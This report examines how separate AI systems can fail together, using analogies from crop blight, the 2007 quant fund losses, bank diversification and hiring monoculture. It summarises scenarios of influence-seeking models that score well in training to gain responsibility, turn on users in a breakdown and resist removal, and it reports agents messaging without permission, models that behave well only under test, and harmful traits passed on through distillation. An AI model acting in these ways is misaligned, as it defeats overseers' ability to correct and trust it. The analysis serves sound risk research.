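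The comparison between the spread of crop disease and the spread of AI failures holds only in part. A false record that deceives one model but not others will spread less easily through a mixed population, as rice blast does in a field of mixed varieties. But mixing protected the rice partly because wind scatters spores at random, and most land on plants they cannot infect. An attacker may be able to find out which model each AI system uses and contact only the vulnerable ones. The other systems would then neither dilute nor block the attack, though they would still be working afterwards.

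Mixed crops can favour fungal strains that overcome several kinds of resistance, but Castro explains that such strains often infect each variety less efficiently than a specialised strain does. Deliberate attackers do not face this trade-off, because they can write a separate attack for each AI model and put them all in one program. Each attack takes work to develop, but combining them does not make any of them less effective.

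AI failures can also spread faster than the blight, which took about six months to travel from the south-eastern states to the Canadian border. By late that summer, pathologists had already identified the blight's cause and a possible remedy. A harmful message or faulty update can reach AI systems around the world before anyone has begun to investigate.

Repairs can spread just as fast. Maize growers had to wait for new seed to be produced, but a developer can send a correction to every copy of a model within hours. This gives uniform AI systems an advantage that uniform crops lack, because one correction may fix them all, while a mixed population might need one from each developer. The advantage depends on the developer finding the fault and on the update channel still working. An update can also introduce a new fault into every copy at once, whereas a seed company cannot change a crop that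 is already planted.

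## Market and development records: how separate risks become correlated again

Chum salmon stocks became more correlated after 1990 even though the number of stocks stayed the same. Investment funds, banks and AI models can also grow more alike while remaining separate, and counting them won't reveal it. *Recorrelation* is the process by which separate risks start to occur together again. Finance has a long record of it, including cases where each firm's sensible precautions made joint failure more likely. The evidence from AI is newer and mostly concerns how similar models' answers are, not whether deployed systems have failed together.

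### Forced selling in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, a group of hedge funds that were supposed to be safe from stock market swings suffered unprecedented losses. The funds used statistical models to choose shares. Each fund bought shares its model favoured and sold borrowed shares its model disfavoured, in roughly equal amounts, so that the gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would cancel out.

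According to Khandani and Lo's *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), quantitative equity funds lost heavily on 7 and 8 August, although the wider share and bond markets moved little and no other type of hedge fund reported major losses. On 9 August the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 3%, and most of the funds kept losing money. Much of the movement reversed on 10 August. The following week, newspapers reported losses for the month of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently profitable funds. Goldman Sachs's finance chief said that "25-standard deviation moves" had occurred several days in a row. If returns followed a bell curve, even one such day would not be expected in the history of the universe, so the risk estimates must have been wrong.

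Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded cash after losses on other investments. The fund's sales pushed down the prices of shares it owned, and its purchases to replace borrowed shares it had sold short pushed those prices up. Other funds had used similar methods to build similar portfolios, so they lost money on both sides and cut their own positions, which moved prices further. The funds whose portfolios overlapped most with the seller's lost the most.

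Borrowing made this worse. Suppose a fund holds L dollars of shares for every dollar of its investors' money and wants to keep that ratio. After a loss it must sell some shares:

Forced sale = (L − 1) × loss

A fund with $800 million of shares and $100 million of investors' money has a ratio of 8. A 2% fall in its shares costs it $16 million, and it must then sell $112 million of shares to return to that ratio. A fund that hasn't borrowed has a ratio of 1 and doesn't have to sell any. According to Khandani and Lo, competition had been reducing the profits from this kind of trading for years, and funds had borrowed more to maintain their returns. The strategy therefore became more fragile as investors put more money into it.

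The funds keep their records secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy that buys the previous day's worst-performing shares and sells its best. The simulation reproduced the losses of August 2007 but showed no sign of stress in August 1998, a similar period of turmoil. The rebound on 10 August also fits their explanation, since forced sales move prices only temporarily. Bad news about the companies would have had a lasting effect. They called their conclusions tentative. Their second paper of the same name, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), used transaction data and found that the selling had begun earlier. It concludes that the losses occurred because funds sold throughout July and the first week of August, and because traders who normally absorb such sales temporarily withdrew from 8 August.

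Each fund held several hundred positions, which protected it against trouble at any one company but gave it more holdings in common with other funds. Few people in the market knew how crowded the strategy had become.

AI systems could become correlated in a similar way if they fall back on the same limited resource. A hundred companies might use different models but all plan to switch to the same rival model, or to staff from the same agency, when their own model fails. Those plans would look independent until several companies needed them on the same day. In the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026, traffic moved from failed servers to working ones, which made the working servers more likely to fail too. The comparison with funds has limits, because prices connect every trader in a market within seconds, while AI systems that neither trade nor share capacity have no such connection.

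There is little evidence that AI has made banks' risks more correlated. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) studied 809 US financial institutions and concluded that the banking system is becoming "algorithmically coupled". It counted a bank as an adopter if the bank's filings mentioned generative AI, and found that banks tended to be more profitable when others of similar size had adopted it. Banks may be learning from one another, which is Kikuchi's explanation for the higher profits. The result does not show that the banks use the same models or would fail together.

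### Banks that diversify alike

*Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that diversification can make each bank safer but a joint failure more likely. A model with two banks and two unrelated assets is enough to show this.

Suppose two assets each end the year worth anything from 0 to 100, independently and with every value equally likely, and two banks each owe their depositors 20. A bank that holds only one asset has a 20% chance of failing, because it fails if that asset ends below 20. If the banks hold different assets, both fail 4% of the time. If each bank instead holds half of each asset, its chance of failing drops to 8%, because it fails only if the average of the two values is below 20. But the banks now have identical portfolios, so if one fails, the other does too.

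| Share of each bank's money in the other bank's asset | A given bank fails | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| 25% | 10.7% | 16% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The increase in joint failures does not depend on these particular numbers. If both assets end below 20, their average does too, so whenever both specialised banks fail, both diversified banks also fail. The diversified banks also fail together in some years that would ruin only one specialised bank, such as when one asset ends at 5 and the other at 30, for an average of 17.5.

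The best arrangement depends on how much worse a joint failure is than two separate ones. If it is no worse, the even split is best because it has the fewest failures on average. But suppose a joint failure does as much harm as ten single failures, perhaps because no healthy bank is left to take over the customers. The average annual harm is then equivalent to 0.72 single failures if the banks specialise, 0.64 if they put 25% in the other asset, and 0.80 if they split their money evenly. Wagner found that once joint failures do extra harm, full diversification is no longer best, and the best amount of diversification may be very small.

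In 2011, Beale and colleagues studied the same tension in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. In their models, the expected cost of multiple failures depended largely on how much risk the banks took and how much they differed from one another. They suggested that regulators could encourage banks to diversify in different ways. If the example had four independent assets, the two banks could hold separate pairs. Each would still have an 8% chance of failing, but both would fail only 0.64% of the time.

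Organisations that each combine several AI models can still fail in the same way if they all choose the same models. If two hospitals both average the scores of the same two sepsis models, each may miss fewer patients than it would with one model, but both will tend to miss the same kinds of patients. If four good models were available, each hospital could use a different pair. A purchasing guide that recommended the same models to every hospital would remove that difference, even if those models were the best combination for each hospital individually.

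### Firms that choose the same better algorithm

Monoculture can also arise because each firm chooses the most accurate tool available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that this can leave every firm worse off, even without an unusual shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluators or with an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Evaluators at different firms make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

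Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to the firm that hires them. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies the probability of a ranking by 0.5 if a firm's evaluators produce it, and by 0.46 if the algorithm does. The evaluators then rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Other firm uses its own evaluators | Other firm uses the algorithm |
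|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own evaluators | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But each averages 61.8 when both adopt it, compared with 62.1 when neither does.

The loss falls on the firm that hires second. If it uses the same algorithm as the first firm, it has to take the second-ranked candidate because the top one has already been hired. Its own evaluators would give it a fresh opinion, and may find that the first firm overlooked the best candidate.

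Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for evaluators of any accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because a rival that makes more mistakes leaves better candidates behind.

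The loss in the example is only about 0.5%, and a much more accurate algorithm would benefit both firms. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* argues that if firms are free to refuse the shared algorithm, the loss can only be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, but it leaves the question open for other kinds of market. A shared ranking can even outperform separate ones if it combines their information. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* tested this with simulations that included a shared ranking based on the average of all the firms' separate estimates.

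These results cover the quality of hires in ordinary conditions and do not count any extra harm from many firms making the same mistake at once. An averaged ranking has the same drawback as even diversification among banks, because each firm makes better decisions but all of them make the same errors. A firm that switches to the popular model gets all of the gain in accuracy and bears only part of the added risk of joint failure. Firms that choose freely are therefore likely to end up with less diversity than a society worried about joint failures would want, even if the loss in ordinary years is small.

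### Copying and shared training

AI models can also become alike because developers train them on the same data or on one another's outputs. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher labels septic patients without fever as healthy, the student can learn the same mistake even if its design is different.

A student model can also pick up traits that nobody can see in its teacher's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a student on those lists. The student's chance of naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. Students picked up harmful tendencies in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the data. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from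 different base models. A record of each system's base model and teacher would therefore show where to look for this transfer, which inspecting the training data would not reveal.

Models can have the same gap even if nobody copied one from another. *Monoculture Robust Learning* shows that training several models on the same data with different random choices can remove some joint errors, but not errors caused by a whole group of people missing from the data. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare form of sepsis. A random set of 3,000 patients has a 5% chance of including nobody with the condition, and every model trained on that set may then miss it. If five developers each collect data on their own random set of 3,000 patients, the chance that all five sets lack the condition is about three in ten million.

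A single shared set of 15,000 patients has the same tiny chance of lacking the condition. Pooling data therefore does not raise this risk if it makes the dataset larger, and it is better for each model. The larger set would not help if all its records came from hospitals that never diagnose the condition.

### How alike models' answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers are on tasks with no single right answer. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests, converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some models also used the same phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in different countries, both wrote "Elevate your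 iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Two metaphors about time share a subject and much of their vocabulary even if the ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But the original study had no human answers for comparison, so its scores cannot show whether models are more alike than people.

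Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided the problem of scoring similarity by asking for single words. Parikh asked 105 models to name an item in each of 95 categories, and also to pick any word, and collected up to eight answers per prompt from each model. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer 95% of those for tools. In the 20 categories where Parikh could compare the models with records of people's first answers, the most common answer accounted for an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. The comparison is rough because the people were American students in about 2004 who had to list as many items as they could.

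Parikh also tested open models whose developers had published versions from different stages of training. In one of them, OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% after training on example responses, then changed little in later stages. Some of the rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all. But even before it was trained on example responses, the model ranked the most common answer above the other popular ones in 68% of categories. This suggests that the preference came largely from the original training text, and that training on example responses made the model follow it more consistently.

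Models from the same family gave the same rare answers more often than their general tendencies would predict. But two DeepSeek models built on the same base, V3-0324 and V3.2, differed in their most common answer in 40 of the 96 categories. Further training can therefore make related models differ, as well as making unrelated ones more similar.

Asking models for variety has had mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers by changing the prompts. But when Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers. Asking for something unusual may only move models from one common answer to another.

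Choosing oak is not an error, and similar word choices do not show that models would fail together. But similar choices could cause trouble when many agents need to choose differently from one another. If thousands of agents each pick a "random" minute to retry a failed payment service, and most pick the same one, they may overload the service again.

### Whether convergence is growing

Two 2026 studies looked for a trend and got different results. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had 18 models rank the sentences in 120 web documents by importance. They measured how much the models' top choices overlapped beyond what the sentences' length and position would predict. Pairs of 2024 models scored 0.056, and pairs of 2026 models scored 0.178. Pairs of human readers, who had highlighted the documents for their own purposes, scored 0.040.

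The rise may reflect the choice of models, since three of the six 2026 models were leading ones and none of the five 2024 models was. Nakayashiki and Watanabe later added four OpenAI models released within a few months of one another and found no steady increase. The gap between models and people also depends on the method. Two leading models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, agreed with each other 5.1 times as much as two readers did. This fell to 3.1 times when the researchers randomly sampled the models' choices the same way they had sampled the readers'.

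Parikh found no general trend after separating smaller models from larger ones. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more typical answers, but several of the newest Claude models gave less typical ones. The evidence that models are alike is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are becoming more alike. More accurate models tend to make more similar errors, which is a reason to expect further convergence as models improve. However, the Claude and DeepSeek results suggest that this convergence is not inevitable.

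### Common rules

A shared rule can make systems safer on average but cause their remaining failures to coincide. Suppose ten companies run similar AI systems, each with an independent 2% chance of serious failure per year. A regulator requires all ten to install the same safety filter, which cuts each system's risk to 0.5%. Of that, 0.4 percentage points come from a flaw in the filter that would make all ten fail at once. The average number of failures falls from 0.2 to 0.05 a year, but the chance that all ten fail together rises from practically zero to 0.4%. The rule reduces harm on average unless losing all ten at once does more harm than about 48 separate failures.

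If every developer trains its models to pass the same test, weaknesses the test doesn't cover may remain in all of them. Many developers also use AI models to score answers during training. Jiang and colleagues compared such scoring models with 31,250 human judgements and found that the models matched people less well on answers people disagreed about. Developers who use scoring models with the same preferences may push their own models towards the same answers.

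Firms can also follow the rules without noticing that they share a supplier. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, examined four sets of rules, including UK financial regulation and the EU's AI Act. All four take a similar approach, in which firms identify risks, introduce safeguards, monitor for failures and make corrections. But suppliers often know about risks that they do not disclose to the firms using their AI. A hundred banks could each follow every step without learning that they all depend on the same flawed model. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation should also cover the supply chain.

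Regulators can keep some diversity by specifying a result instead of a method. For example, a rule could require software to detect a certain share of septic patients who have no fever, and let suppliers decide how. But checking several methods costs more than checking one, and requiring a single method may be worth the risk if it is much safer than the others. A standard can also include a backup that works differently, as NIST did when it selected HQC as a backup to ML-KEM.

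### Attackers who look for common flaws

Accident records can greatly understate how often systems would fail together under attack. Suppose ten AI models each have 100 flaws, 99 unique to that model and one shared by all ten. If ordinary use triggers each flaw equally often, only 1% of a model's failures come from the shared flaw. An attacker who can test each flaw they find on all ten models will use only the shared one. The models may then fail together in nearly every successful attack, even though the models themselves haven't changed.

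Attackers also have a reason to choose popular models. If flaws take equal effort to find, an attack on a model with 70% of users reaches seven times as many people as an attack on a model with 10%. This gives firms a selfish reason to avoid the most popular model, which works against the pressure that Kleinberg and Raghavan describe. But using a less common model protects firms less as flaws become easier to find, because it is then worthwhile for attackers to target those models too.

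Defenders can test each new flaw found in one system on all the others. The share of flaws exploitable in more than one system is a better guide to the danger from attackers than the correlation between ordinary failures.

### Conditions, early signs and countermeasures

| Condition | Early signs | Countermeasures | Basis for applying it to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding under stress | Many organisations rely on the same fallback, with little spare capacity | Stress tests that include all of them at once, and reserved capacity | Mainly analogy with hedge funds; AI evidence from simulated trading only |
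| Diversifying alike | Organisations adopt the same set of models | Different sets for different organisations | Analogy with banks |
| Individual incentives | Most buyers move to the top-ranked model | Support for good alternatives, at least in essential services | Theory about shared algorithms in hiring |
| Copying and shared training | Models have the same base, teacher or gaps in their data, or give the same rare wrong answers | Records of each model's origins, different base models, and data on missing groups | AI experiments, though not on failures in real use |
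| Common rules | Everyone installs the same fix or trains for the same test | Rules about results, varied tests, and backups that work differently | Mainly analogy with banks; some AI evidence on scoring models |
| Adversaries | Flaws found in one system also work in others | Tests of each flaw on every system, and a backup with different weaknesses | General reasoning about attackers, with no measured rate for AI |

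## Expert judgement and scenarios: AI failure on the scale of a civilisation

Experts disagree about whether diversity would make a civilisation-scale AI failure less likely, partly because they have different failures in mind. Some fear that many systems will break down at once, while others worry more about a single developer making a mistake, or about people losing control so gradually that they never notice a breakdown. Their arguments can show how such a failure might happen and what it would require, but not how likely it is.

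### A correlated automation failure

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a society that hands much of its work to AI systems, many of which then fail at once. The scenario assumes that researchers have not solved *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

The scenario begins with companies, police forces and governments giving AI systems more responsibility because the systems are useful. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that these systems would be numerous, fast and expert in their fields, and that people would probably automate deploying them too. The world would then become hard for people to understand.

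Some of the systems might behave well only to gain influence. Developers keep the versions of a model that score best in training. A model that seeks influence has a reason to score well, because good performers get more responsibility. Its scores may therefore match those of a model that does what people want. Stricter tests may only favour models that are better at appearing harmless.

At first, failures are isolated. An automated company might run off with its customers' money, and people would deal with it. But if they deal with every small failure quickly, they may never see a medium-sized one that warns them of the larger risk. Eventually they depend on AI so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. Systems that seek influence then have less reason to cooperate, because they may gain more from a breakdown than from staying useful.

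The breakdown starts with a local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few systems fail and make the disturbance larger. Other systems then face conditions unlike those in their training and fail too, and frightened people make matters worse. Afterwards, the AI systems that remain are too capable for people to remove.

Systems fail together in this scenario partly because conditions are unfamiliar, and response diversity would help with that. The change in incentives is harder to guard against. If every influence-seeking system expects to gain from a breakdown, systems with different designs, suppliers and training data could all turn against their users for the same reason. Comparing their wrong answers on a test would not reveal this risk.

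Commenters on the post disagreed about whether incentives would change in this way. One objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose, and so would restrain one another. The commenter compared the scenario to every world leader attempting a coup on the same day, which is possible but not likely. Another replied that such failures don't need much coordination, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders became warlords. The answer may depend on how much the systems' aims differ. A system that would lose its position in a breakdown has a reason to prevent one, so a population is safer if some of its systems would lose than if all expect to gain.

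Christiano acknowledges that any precise account of a catastrophe is very unlikely to come true. In the comments, he says his median expectation is that people will solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### A gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their society without a sudden shock or any AI system plotting against them. Governments need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the armed forces, and companies need workers and customers. This gives both a reason to serve people's interests, even where laws and elections work badly. That reason weakens as AI takes over the work. The effects can reinforce one another. For example, a company that needs few workers could use its profits to lobby for rules that let it employ even fewer.

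In this account, each AI system may do exactly what its owner wants, so there may be no technical failures. Replacing one company's model with another's would make little difference.

Christiano's post describes a similar decline, in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, instead of what people really want, such as less crime. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, asks why people would not simply reverse course, and gives five reasons:

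- Organisations that stop using the systems fall behind. A police chief who gives up a biased predictive algorithm may have to report more crime, which could damage the chief's career.
- People who profit from the systems oppose limits on them.
- The harm is hard to recognise, because for a while most people are better off.
- Society can no longer function without the systems.
- The systems themselves may resist attempts to change them.

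Clarke compares this with the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns, and trade with the British made Māori better off at first. The example is discouraging for institutional distribution because competition pushed many independent chiefs towards the same dependence.

A gradual loss of influence could also leave people without the skills and authority to recover from a sudden breakdown, so a backup is useful only while they still have the power to switch to it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then, he argued, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could stop them from taking it back.

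### Rivals that check one another

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that people could use very capable AI systems safely by having several of them work on a problem and check one another's answers. The systems could then deceive their users only if they coordinated their false answers and none exposed the others. He argues that such collusion is harder among systems that differ in training, knowledge and roles.

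Suppose each of ten systems has a 30% chance of exposing a plot. The plot stays secret about 3% of the time if these chances are independent, but 70% of the time if the ten are copies that respond identically.

This defence works better against collusion than against shared mistakes, because two systems with the same blind spot can approve the same harmful plan without exchanging a message. It also requires control over how the systems communicate. OpenAI lacked that control in July, when about 1,200 of its agents exchanged messages without permission.

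Having several developers and states also means that people can turn to another when one fails, as Anthropic's customers needed to when it withdrew two models in June. In a comment on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman imagined a much larger case, in which AI systems take over the United States and China but Japan's remain under human control, leaving a patchwork of both kinds of state. Shulman thought such intermediate outcomes were unstable, and expected either success or a near-total loss of control. Still, such a patchwork could arise only if more than one state controlled advanced AI.

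Japan survives in this example only because the other two states can't or don't conquer it. If AI gives attackers a decisive advantage, the loss of one powerful state could lead to the loss of the rest, and each additional state would be another place for the catastrophe to start. If defenders have the advantage, each additional state is a backup. The value of spreading power among states therefore depends partly on whether AI favours attackers or defenders in war, which tests of AI models cannot show.

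### More actors, more chances of harm

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains the danger of having many independent actors. In one example, scientists have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, and each must decide whether to publish the discovery. Even if they all mean well, a larger group is more likely to include someone who wrongly concludes that publishing would do more good than harm, and it takes only one scientist to make the discovery public.

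The size of the danger depends on who can act and who can object. Suppose five organisations each judge whether a powerful AI model is safe to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

| Rule | A harmful release goes ahead | A beneficial release does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one organisation can release it | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

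Distributing power among more organisations is dangerous here if it is the power to release the model, and protective if it is the power to block a release. But giving every organisation a veto also stops many beneficial releases. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position be less willing to act alone, and a majority vote is one way to achieve that.

The figures also assume that the five organisations judge independently. If they all follow the same AI model's advice, and the model is wrong 10% of the time, every figure in the table becomes 10%. A country could set up five independent regulators and lose the benefit by letting them all use the same model to assess risk.

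Competition can also make each organisation less careful. Suppose two developers are racing to release a product worth 100 to whichever is first. A developer that skips safety checks is certain to beat a rival that does them, but skipping them adds two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that would cost each developer 1,000, which is an expected loss of 20 each.

| | Rival does the checks | Rival skips them |
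|---|---|---|
| Does the checks | 50 | −20 |
| Skips them | 80 | 10 |

The table shows what a developer can expect to gain. It does better by skipping the checks, whatever its rival does, but each expects only 10 if both skip them, compared with 50 if both do them. A developer with no rival would do the checks, because it would get the 100 anyway. So a monopoly could be safer in this respect, though no other developer could take its place if it failed. An enforceable rule that both developers had to follow would remove the reason to skip the checks and keep the second developer. Enforcement is difficult between states. Christiano expects countries that slow down on their own to fall behind quickly, economically and militarily.

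### How many systems have to fail

Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about how many systems have to fail before society loses something it cannot replace.

| What causes the catastrophe | Example | Effect of architectural diversity | Effect of institutional distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | One model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen | Harmful if an attacker can choose the weakest model | Harmful if each organisation can act alone, helpful if each can veto |
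| Failure of a critical share | So many automated services stop that repair crews cannot restore them | Helpful if a shock usually disables less than the critical share | Helpful if the organisations can repair their systems separately |
| Failure of every system | All of a country's payment networks stop | Very helpful if their weaknesses differ | Helpful if no single supplier or authority can stop them all |
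| No technical failure | People gradually lose influence | Little effect | Can preserve places where people remain in charge, unless competition forces them to follow |

Christiano's sudden breakdown happens only if a critical share of systems fails. Diversity can then lower the risk from moderate shocks but raise it in severe ones. Suppose ten types of system each provide a tenth of a country's essential services, and the country cannot recover if four or more types fail. In a moderate shock, each type has an independent 20% chance of failing. The chance that at least four fail is 12%, compared with a 20% chance of losing all services if one type provides everything. In a severe shock that raises each type's chance of failing to 50%, the country has an 83% chance of being unable to recover with ten types, compared with 50% with one.

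After the severe shock, the country with ten types would still have about half of its services running on average, whereas a country with one type would have none if that type failed. If the surviving services could help restore the others, the critical share might be higher than four in ten. A war could lower that share by destroying equipment and dispersing repair crews, and could also make each type more likely to fail.

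A service can also move from one row to another. If a country has three payment networks and two close because the third is cheaper, one failure is then enough to stop payments, even if the surviving network has not changed.

Hacker and colleagues classify systemic risks by where they come from. They distinguish failures of a single widely used model, synchronised failures of several models, and failures that arise when AI becomes part of large platforms or public institutions. This helps identify where a problem might start, but someone choosing between one system and several also needs to know how many systems must fail.

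### Layers of protection that fail together

AI developers increasingly rely on *defence in depth*, which means using several safeguards so that one can work when another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) examined how much protection this gives by comparing seven representative alignment techniques against seven *failure modes* to see which failure modes they share. A failure mode is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. If every technique had the same failure modes, using several would provide no more protection than using one.

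Different safety methods can fail for the same reason. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers, or have two models debate a question in front of a human judge. Both methods can fail if people cannot tell a good answer from a persuasive bad one. A method that examines the model's internal workings doesn't depend on that judgement in the same way, though it may fail for other reasons, for example because the model is too complex for researchers to interpret.

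The overlap between the conditions under which techniques fail can matter more than how reliable each technique is. Suppose there are six possible conditions, each with an independent 5% chance of being true. Technique A fails under conditions 1 and 2, B under conditions 1 and 3, and C under conditions 4, 5 and 6. C fails most often, 14% of the time, compared with 10% for A or B. But A and B both fail 5.2% of the time, mostly because of condition 1, while A and C both fail only 1.4% of the time. A developer that already uses A should therefore add C, even though B would do better if each were tested alone.

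Many of these conditions would also persist, whereas ordinary equipment faults come and go. If advanced models can learn to behave well only during tests, this could be true of every company's models for as long as they are in use. Ten companies that use the same three safeguards would then all have the same problem, and running the safeguards more often would not help.

### From hiring to catastrophe

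In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They focus on hiring, and they answer the most common objection by arguing that a shared algorithm does not shut more people out of work. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will go without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. A candidate whom the first employer rejects may be the next employer's first choice, because that first employer has already hired somebody else.

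In the smallest example, two employers each hire one of three candidates. A given candidate misses out in one-third of cases whether the employers share a ranking (two of six possible orders) or use separate ones (12 of 36 combinations).

This defence does not carry over to catastrophes, because it depends on a fixed number of jobs. A mistake about one candidate creates an opening for another, but when a power grid fails, no other grid has to succeed in its place. Hedden and Raghavan also discuss a case closer to catastrophe, in which an employer hires everyone who scores above a fixed mark. A candidate is then more likely to find work if employers use different algorithms. They set this case aside because it implies that diversity creates extra jobs. It is more relevant here, though, because the number of working power grids is not fixed.

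They also argue that one *ensemble*, which combines several algorithms, can do at least as well as the separate algorithms and often better, though they are unsure whether building one is practical. This is a strong argument on accuracy, but an ensemble has the same drawback as an averaged ranking. All its users make the same errors, and a faulty update could affect all of them on the same day. Because an ensemble turns the algorithms' different outputs into a single decision, a society that relies on it loses the protection that separate decisions give when a shared decision is wrong.

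Other parts of the paper apply better to AI failure. Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when everyone uses one algorithm. The same is true of some safety flaws, since investigators have only one system to examine. Hedden and Raghavan also consider candidates who try to trick an algorithm into giving them a high score. A single simple algorithm is an obvious target, but when employers use many algorithms, a candidate can concentrate on tricking one of them. An attacker who needs only one AI model to comply has the same option. An ensemble that averages many scores is harder to trick, because fooling one member changes the average only a little.

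They also argue that variety helps employers learn over time. A single algorithm tends to favour familiar kinds of candidate, while using several lets employers try more kinds and find out who does well. Using varied AI systems could likewise show which designs are reliable. However, an employer can recover from a bad hire, while a society may not recover from the failure of an experimental system that controls its water supply. Trying different designs is most useful where mistakes are small and reversible.

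### What fifty interviews can establish

On 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI Resilience Challenge*. The study is based on interviews with 36 Zurich executives and 14 outside specialists between July and September, as Cueto (2026) reports in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*. It distinguishes *concentration*, in which many organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, from *correlation*, in which separate systems fail in similar ways because they share features such as data or decision logic. These correspond closely to shared dependencies and shared weaknesses.

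The study sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. The mildest zone contains limited, understandable losses that existing insurance could in principle cover, and the most serious contains systemic risks whose causes and scale are hard to determine in advance. A risk can change zones as more organisations adopt AI or improve their controls. Zurich recommends mapping dependencies beyond direct suppliers and testing whether an organisation can override its AI, switch to an alternative or keep critical activities running during a disruption.

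The interviews do not show how likely any of this is. According to Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026), the four zones are conceptual and come without failure probabilities. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) reports that the study did not measure how often systemic failures occur or what they cost.

The number of interviews also overstates the independent evidence. The 36 executives work for one company and probably read many of the same reports. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, averaging all 36 opinions would be about as informative as averaging two independent ones. The 14 outsiders may well have added more independent information than their number suggests.

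An insurer has relevant experience. Its business depends on customers not all making claims at once, so it has a strong reason to look for hidden connections between them. It may also see claims from many companies that don't share information. Zurich thinks correlation could first become visible through claims, complaints, regulatory action and lawsuits at separate organisations. These records could eventually be used to count how often supposedly separate systems fail for the same reason, which the interviews can't measure.

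The study also proposes early warning signs, including higher premiums, lower coverage limits and more exclusions. Cueto cites an August Reuters report that insurers such as QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, not adding exclusions. This could mean they consider the risk manageable, or that they have too few claims to judge it. Either way, insurance prices would be a poor guide to the worst outcomes, because an insurer can't pay for a loss that ruins the insurer too. Zurich acknowledges that insurance cannot absorb every systemic loss.

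### Chinese models in American companies

Security and diversity can conflict. Suppose many American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to customise. A government that considered the models a security risk might bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and support American open models instead.

A company that otherwise relies on American suppliers gains institutional distribution by downloading a Chinese open-weight model, because neither an American supplier nor the Chinese developer can switch off its copy. The gain in architectural diversity is less certain, because models from rival companies in different countries still give many similar answers.

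The same model could also become a new common cause of failure. If thousands of companies adopt it, a hidden flaw would expose them all, whether its developer introduced it deliberately or by accident, and each company would have to install the correction itself. Companies could also come to rely on the model so heavily that it would be difficult to remove. Clarke describes this kind of dependency, and an American model would create it too.

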